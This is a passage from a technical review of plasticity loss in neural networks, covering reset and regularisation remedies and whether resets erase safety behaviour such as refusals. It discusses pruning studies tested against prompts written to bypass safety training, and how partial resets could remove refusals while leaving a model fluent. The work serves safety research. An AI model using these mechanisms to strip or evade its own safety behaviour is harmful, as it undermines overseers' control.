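CPR ranked first in every column, but the ranking of the other methods depended on which body the agent controlled. Shrink and perturb finished far behind continual backpropagation with the ant but well ahead of it with the humanoid. On a sequence of ten robot manipulation tasks, neither continual backpropagation nor ReDo finished better than the same optimiser alone.

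CPR was also the only method that never collapsed on the ant task. McCutcheon and colleagues define a collapse as a lasting drop in return of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak. CPR was still the only method without a collapse when the threshold was 4,000. At a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either, but their returns were rarely high enough to fall that far.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ReDo. McCutcheon and colleagues tuned every method, and the best dormancy threshold they found for ReDo with the ant was 0.65, while Sokar and colleagues used 0.1. At 0.65, ReDo recycles units with up to 65% of the average activity, so a reset no longer leaves the output nearly unchanged. That change in output could explain some of the instability.

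Reset strength involves a tradeoff. With a low $\rho$, the ant's performance gradually declined, while a high $\rho$ kept the ant adaptable but lowered its best returns. Values of $\rho$ between 0.01 and 0.05 prevented collapse with both bodies. McCutcheon and colleagues also found that collecting more experience before each update delayed the collapse of ordinary agents, which fits Baveja and colleagues' account of noisy gradients.

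### Regularising the spectrum

Some remedies act on the spectrum of the weights or the features throughout training. Spectral regularisation keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1. Prakash and colleagues combine an ordinary penalty on large weights with a reward for a high effective rank of the features:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2-\beta\,\operatorname{erank}$$

The method is meant to keep the loss curved in many directions. It approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's input features and one from the gradients at its output. The rank of the combination is the product of the two ranks, so if the features have rank 50 and the gradients rank 10, the approximation has rank 500. Raising the feature rank to 100 would double that, but only if the gradient rank didn't fall. The method includes the penalty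 on large weights because the approximation omits part of the true Hessian.

They compared the combination with other remedies on four continual-learning problems.

| Remedy | Permuted digits | ImageNet pairs | Incremental CIFAR | Ant on changing ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank and weight penalty | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Weight penalty alone | kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Effective rank alone | lost | lost | lost | lost |
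| Continual backpropagation | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Layer normalisation and weight penalty | lost | kept | kept | kept |
| Spectral regularisation | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| None | lost | lost | lost | lost |

"Kept" means that the network kept its plasticity. Only the combination kept it on all four problems. Spectral regularisation roughly doubled the training time. Prakash and colleagues have no results for language models, where they expect their method would have to act on selected layers or adapters.

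### Does a better reading mean better learning?

Maheshwari and colleagues found that every full reset lowered the weight norm and the share of dormant units and raised a measure of feature rank. A fresh network has good readings on all three, so full resets can't show which of these changes helped restore the ability to learn, or whether any did.

A metric can improve without any improvement in learning. Prakash and colleagues' networks lost plasticity on all four problems when the training program rewarded only effective rank. Much the same happened to Lewandowski and colleagues' leaky-ReLU network with a rank penalty. In McCutcheon and colleagues' ant experiment, continual backpropagation and CPR both kept the share of dormant units nearly flat, yet some of the continual backpropagation runs collapsed.

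Deleting units is an even simpler way to improve a reading. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units as they appeared, and the agents performed about as well as before. In the earlier example of a layer with average activities of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, deleting the last unit cuts the dormant share from 25% to zero, although the network still computes the same function. The benefit of ReDo must therefore come from what the recycled units learn afterwards.

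A weight penalty can inflate Hessian rank in a similar way. The penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ adds $2\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss. A strong enough penalty would lift all the eigenvalues above any fixed threshold, even if the task loss were flat. Developers should therefore measure curvature on the task loss alone.

Improving one metric can worsen another. McCutcheon and colleagues counted the units whose pre-activation was positive on more than 90% of inputs. These units are far from dormant, but they act almost linearly. Networks trained with the methods that most reduced dormancy tended to have more of them early in training.

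Learning can also recover without any change in the network, as it did when Grieco and colleagues reset only the policy noise of their robot arm. Because the weights stayed the same, the reset did not change the weight norm, or the dormancy and feature rank on any fixed set of inputs.

The best evidence that a metric recovers along with learning is for the Hessian spectrum and readout transmission. Prakash and colleagues found that several remedies designed for different problems, including continual backpropagation, all kept the spectrum broad. When they removed their own regulariser, the spectrum collapsed and plasticity was lost. But the regulariser also changes the weights and features, and Baveja and colleagues' weight-decay network failed to learn despite a high Hessian rank. Ren and colleagues found that a larger fall in readout transmission predicted a larger benefit from restoring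 the readout. They also proved that the decline can reinforce itself, because when less of the error signal reaches the earlier layers, more learning happens in the readout, which can narrow the signal further.

A remedy that directly targets a metric also makes that metric less useful as a warning. If ReDo runs every 1,000 updates, a low share of dormant units may show only that ReDo ran recently. A developer should therefore repeat the test training on copies of the agent saved before and after the remedy. None of these trials included this comparison.

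## Whether resets preserve safety-relevant behaviour

A reset that restores an agent's ability to learn may also erase safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding hazards. Most trials of resets measure only how well the agent does its task afterwards. The most direct evidence on safety comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers can set a numerical safety limit and record how often an agent breaks it.

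### Safety costs after a reset

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested resets in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn rewards for completing tasks and incur a cost when they enter a hazardous state. In one task, a simple point robot had to reach a goal. In another, it had to press buttons in order. In the third, a car-like robot had to reach a goal. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

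The agents had a safety critic, a network that estimates future costs. To be cautious, they judged each action by the average of the worst half of its possible outcomes, which adds about 0.8 standard deviations to the expected cost. An action with an expected cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 therefore counts as about 28.

Kim and colleagues compared ordinary agents, agents fully reset every 400,000 updates, and an ensemble of two agents reset in turn. Over five runs per method, plain resets raised returns slightly, but safety costs rose sharply after each reset. The agents had forgotten which states to avoid and could keep entering them until the safety critic relearned this. The ensemble earned higher returns than plain resets, with much lower safety costs. Kim and colleagues plot the costs but don't report totals.

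The ensemble works by shifting control away from the newly reset member. Each member proposes an action, and the safety critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the cost $\hat C_k$ of each proposal. The probability of choosing member $k$'s action on safety grounds is

$$p^c_k=\frac{e^{-\hat C_k/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat C_j/\alpha}}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ favours the safer action more strongly. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, and the estimated costs are 10 for the trained member's action and 20 for the new member's. The new member then has a 0.7% chance of acting. The program averages this figure with a similar probability based on expected reward. If the two count equally and the reward-based probability is 10%, the new member acts about 5% of the time.

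A newly reset ensemble member can therefore still cause harm. Maheshwari and colleagues found that the returns of such ensembles still dropped sharply after resets when the agents made only one update per step. AltNet should reduce harm further, because a reset network trains before it acts, but the researchers measured only returns.

### Keeping to a limit while tasks change

An agent can also lose safe behaviour without a reset. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, they removed some of the robot's legs or put them back, but they kept the speed limit the same.

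They compared ordinary PPO with three methods that enforce the limit during training. Constrained policy optimization restricts each update so that the agent should stay within the limit. Lagrangian PPO penalises costs and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training, and a variant makes this adjustment with a feedback controller. They also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Their own method, Safe EWC, combines EWC with a reward from which five times the cost is subtracted.

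In the table below, forgetting is the reward an agent has lost by the time it returns to a task, relative to the range of its rewards on that task. Cost is the number of steps above the speed limit per visit to a task.

| Method | Cheetah, forgetting | Cheetah, cost | Ant, forgetting | Ant, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
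| Constrained policy optimization | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.284 | 831 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| Lagrangian PPO with controller | 0.242 | 577 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that methods with lower costs, meaning they break limits less often, tend to forget more. Constrained policy optimization fits this pattern best, with low costs and by far the most forgetting. But with the ant, both Lagrangian methods forgot very little even though their costs were roughly a tenth of ordinary PPO's.

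The tradeoff between safety and performance was worse in a third environment, where a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. Safe EWC cut the cost by about 80% compared with PPO and EWC, but the arm's success rate fell from 88% to 14%. Constrained policy optimization kept a success rate of 85%, but its cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it later returned to the button, although the rule about the mug never changed.

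An agent can commit few safety violations without having learned to be safe. A full reset would probably reduce a simulated cheetah's violations for a while, because an untrained cheetah can't run fast enough to break the speed limit. In Safety Gym, a full reset increased violations because an untrained robot blunders into hazards. A language model with random weights would write harmless gibberish. A partial reset that left a language model fluent but removed its refusals would be more dangerous.

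### Safety units that look dormant

Suppose a unit in a language model has an activity of 5 on harmful requests and 0 on all others, and the average activity in its layer is 1. The unit's dormancy score is its average activity divided by the layer's average. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the score is 0.0005, and a program that resets units scoring below 0.01 would reset it. If 1% of the requests used to measure activity were harmful, the score would be 0.05 and the program would keep the unit. With the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues mostly used, more than 2% of the requests would have to be harmful for the program to keep it.

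Resetting the unit with ReDo changes nothing on ordinary requests, because the unit was inactive on them, but it removes the unit's entire contribution to the next layer on harmful requests. A developer who compared the model's answers before and after the reset on a day's traffic could miss this damage, because that traffic might contain no harmful requests.

Continual backpropagation could also reset this unit, even if its outgoing weights were large. With a typical decay of 1% per example, the unit's usefulness score would shrink by a factor of more than 20,000 over 1,000 ordinary requests.

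Partial resets could also erase a silent ReLU unit, but more slowly. Because the unit has no gradient, each calibrated partial reset in McCutcheon and colleagues' method would move it 1.5% of the way towards a fresh initialisation. After 100 resets, its outgoing weights would shrink to about 22% of their original size unless training had rebuilt them.

This example is close to a worst case. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *Addition by Subtraction* that some units involved in safety also serve other functions. These units would also be active on ordinary requests, so a dormancy-based reset would probably spare them. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the units behind a model's refusals look dormant on ordinary traffic.

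### Evidence from pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to save computation. Immediately after ReDo resets a unit, the network gives the same outputs as it would if that unit had been pruned, which makes pruning a useful comparison. It is only an analogy, because a reset unit, unlike a pruned one, can learn again, and because pruning studies often remove units that are far from dormant.

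Safety behaviour can depend on a small fraction of a model's units. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite several studies in which removing between 1% and 5% of the units greatly weakened the effects of safety training but barely affected the model's general abilities. Researchers in these studies chose the units deliberately, so resetting units without regard to their role in safety would probably do less damage to safety behaviour per unit.

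Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, measured refusals after pruning that was meant only to save computation. They pruned 30% of the input channels (roughly, the outputs of individual units) to certain weight matrices in Llama-2-7B-chat, then tested the model on prompts written to get around safety training. The model refused 32% of the prompts when they pruned channels at random, and 38% when they used a standard method that removes the channels least important for the current input. Protecting the channels most active on harmful prompts raised the refusal rate to 57%.

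Protection also reduced the damage in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With 30% of the channels pruned, the model failed to refuse 16.9% of the time under the standard method and 9.2% with protection, judged against the unpruned model. Patel and colleagues apply this protection only when a prompt produces activity closer to a stored harmful pattern than to a harmless one. That works for pruning that changes with each prompt, but a reset persists across prompts, so a developer would have to protect the channels regardless of the prompt.

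Removing units can also restore safety behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that R1, a language model trained for reasoning, regained its safety behaviour after researchers pruned units associated with reasoning. They concluded that its safety training had survived but no longer took effect on harmful prompts. A reset might therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on which units it changes.

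### Returning to an earlier version

Some resets return weights to an earlier version of the model instead of to random values. If that version is a base model from before safety training, the reset undoes part of the safety training by design. Suppose the log-odds that a model refuses a request are −2 in the base model and 4 after safety training, when it refuses about 98% of the time. If log-odds change in proportion to the weights, a reset that averages the two models' weights lowers the log-odds to 1 and the refusal rate to about 73%. Real networks are not this regular, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

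Liu and colleagues followed such a blend with a reset of the units behind the fine-tuned model's most overconfident words. If the examples used to find those words included refusals, this reset would probably target the opening words of a refusal, because safety training makes a model confident in them. Adding safety examples to the measuring data protects units from a reset based on dormancy, but it could make units more likely to be reset under this method.

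The whole repair also damaged abilities that Liu and colleagues were not trying to change. It cut the model's score on a set of science questions from 13.7 to 2.6 before reinforcement learning. Training with rewards for correct mathematics answers then raised the score to 26.2, compared with 21.3 for the unrepaired model. So abilities can return without direct training, perhaps partly because the model relearns how to present its answers. But rewarding correct mathematics provides little incentive to resume refusing harmful requests.

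Applying the repair after a false alarm would also do some harm. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a moderately trained model that had lost little plasticity, the model's final average on mathematics fell from 20.0 to 18.9, while its average on other subjects rose from 14.1 to 16.3.

A developer can choose a safer version of the model to reset to. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) describes a method that periodically resets a language model to a running average of its recent weights, then resets the average to the model's starting weights. If the starting weights already include safety training, the reset doesn't return the model to a state before that training. In tests that included a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion weights, the method earned more reward with less drift from the starting model. It was designed to limit side effects of training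 with human feedback, so these results provide little evidence about restoring plasticity or preserving refusals.

The natural version to reset a continually learning agent to would be the latest one that passed both its safety tests and a test of correctability. This reset would still undo some of what the agent has learned since, including any later corrections. Resetting to the base model would be worse, because it would add to the drift towards pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues found.

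No published study appears to have reset a safety-trained language model to restore its plasticity and then measured whether it still refused harmful requests. Research on pruning, model merging and continual learning uses similar operations and may include relevant tests under other names. The argument that resets endanger refusals currently relies on the Safety Gym results, the analogy with pruning and the way each method chooses which weights to change.

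### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard against resetting a rarely active safety unit is to include safety examples when measuring activity, but mixing them into ordinary data may not be enough. Suppose 1% of the measuring data are harmful requests, spread evenly over 20 topics, and a unit responds to only one topic. If its activity on that topic is 5, its average over all the data is 0.0025, which is still below a dormancy threshold of 0.01. A developer should instead score each unit separately on every topic and spare it if it passes the threshold on any of them. This takes only some extra forward passes, but it can't protect behaviour that no example covers.

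Another option is to protect the weights or units on which safe behaviour depends. Coursey and colleagues tried a version of this in which EWC gives less protection to weights behind costly actions. It estimates the importance of weight $i$ from $N$ recorded actions as

$$F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{c_n+1}\left(\frac{\partial\log p_n}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of action $n$ and $p_n$ the probability the agent gave it. The method hardly helped. The cheetah's cost was 6,294, compared with 6,423 for ordinary EWC, and the ant's was slightly higher than with ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that preserving "safe" weights is not enough to keep an agent within its limits.

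That conclusion may be too strong for agents that start out safe. In the running tasks, the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, so even an action that broke the speed limit kept half its influence on the formula. And because this method did not subtract costs from the reward, the agents had never learned to keep to the limit, so they had little safe behaviour to preserve. A fairer test would apply the protection to an agent that already kept to its limit. Even then, a protected unit's inputs can change when earlier layers learn something new.

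Rehearsal, or retraining on stored safety examples, can rebuild behaviour damaged by a reset. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that full resets without stored experience risk catastrophic forgetting. But Kim and colleagues' agents kept all their stored experience and still often acted unsafely, because they were in use while relearning. A developer should therefore reset and retrain a copy while the old version stays in use, much as AltNet does with its two networks. If the old version has learned to behave badly, it may need tighter restrictions in the meantime.

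Too much rehearsal can interfere with new learning. In Coursey and colleagues' cheetah experiment, an agent that mixed old experience into its training forgot less than any other agent, but its final reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for ordinary PPO. A developer would have to find a mixture of old and new experience that restores refusals without cancelling the benefit of the reset.

The copy should pass safety tests on each topic separately before it replaces the old version. If a reset lowers the refusal rate on one topic out of 20 from 99% to 90%, the average falls by only 0.45 percentage points. SafeAnchor's alarm, which Guo and colleagues set at a fall of 5%, would not go off. But 50 prompts on that topic would produce about five failures, compared with one or none before the reset. The developer should also check that the model still gives sensible answers to harmless questions.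 Patel and colleagues suspect that heavily pruned models sometimes looked less toxic only because their writing had become less coherent.

### Spreading safety behaviour over more units

Training can also make refusals less dependent on any small group of units. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko identify the units that matter most for a model's safety, then train the model to prefer safe answers while switching these units off in stages, starting with the most important. This is meant to make the rest of the network learn to refuse. They switch all the units back on after training. The training data contain only 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers and 1,000 ordinary or harmless examples.

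They tested the result by searching each model again for units important to safety, removing them in five rounds and scoring the model's answers to 313 harmful prompts. A score of 0 means a refusal or a useless answer, and higher scores mean more harmful detail. They then averaged each prompt's highest score across the rounds. For four models with 2 to 8 billion weights, this average fell from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33.

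Most of this improvement came from switching off the safety units gradually. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.71 without extra training and 0.52 after the same training with all units on. It was 0.38 when the researchers switched off all the safety units at once, and 0.23 when they did so gradually. Tripling the number of removal rounds raised the gradual method's score only to 0.27. The models did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. Out of 100 harmless requests containing alarming words, the number refused rose from 2 to 4 in one model and stayed level or fell in the others.

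A model trained in this way would probably keep more of its safety behaviour after a reset that happened to include a few safety units, though Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test resets. They also acknowledge that current methods for finding safety units are imperfect, and they did not directly measure how widely safety behaviour had spread. Blending the model heavily with a base model might still weaken its safety behaviour, because blending changes every weight.

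### When protection makes correction harder

Protecting safety behaviour from resets may also protect it from correction. EWC shows how this can happen. It adds a penalty to the loss $L$ for each earlier task,

$$L(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

where $\theta^*_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after that task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correction would move one weight from 0 to 1, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. If $n$ earlier tasks each add a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$, training settles at

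$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+n}$$

After one protected task, the weight moves halfway to the value the correction requires, but after nine it moves only a tenth of the way, however long training continues. The correction falls short even though the usual metrics may show no loss of plasticity.

Protection can also preserve unsafe behaviour. Patel and colleagues protect the channels most active on harmful prompts because these include the ones involved in refusals. If an agent has already learned to comply with such prompts, the same rule could protect the channels that produce its harmful answers. A developer should therefore choose which channels to protect using a version of the agent that passed its safety tests.

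Safety training sometimes needs correction too, for example when an agent refuses harmless medical questions. Spreading refusals over more of the network could make such mistakes harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test whether their models responded more slowly to later training. Researchers could test this by giving the same new training to copies saved before and after the extra safety training and comparing how quickly they learn.

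If the protected copy responds to correction much more slowly, the developer could lift the protection during the correction and restore it afterwards. The new training could alter the safety behaviour while the protection is off, so the developer should do this on a copy that nobody is using, with rehearsal throughout and a full set of safety tests before release.
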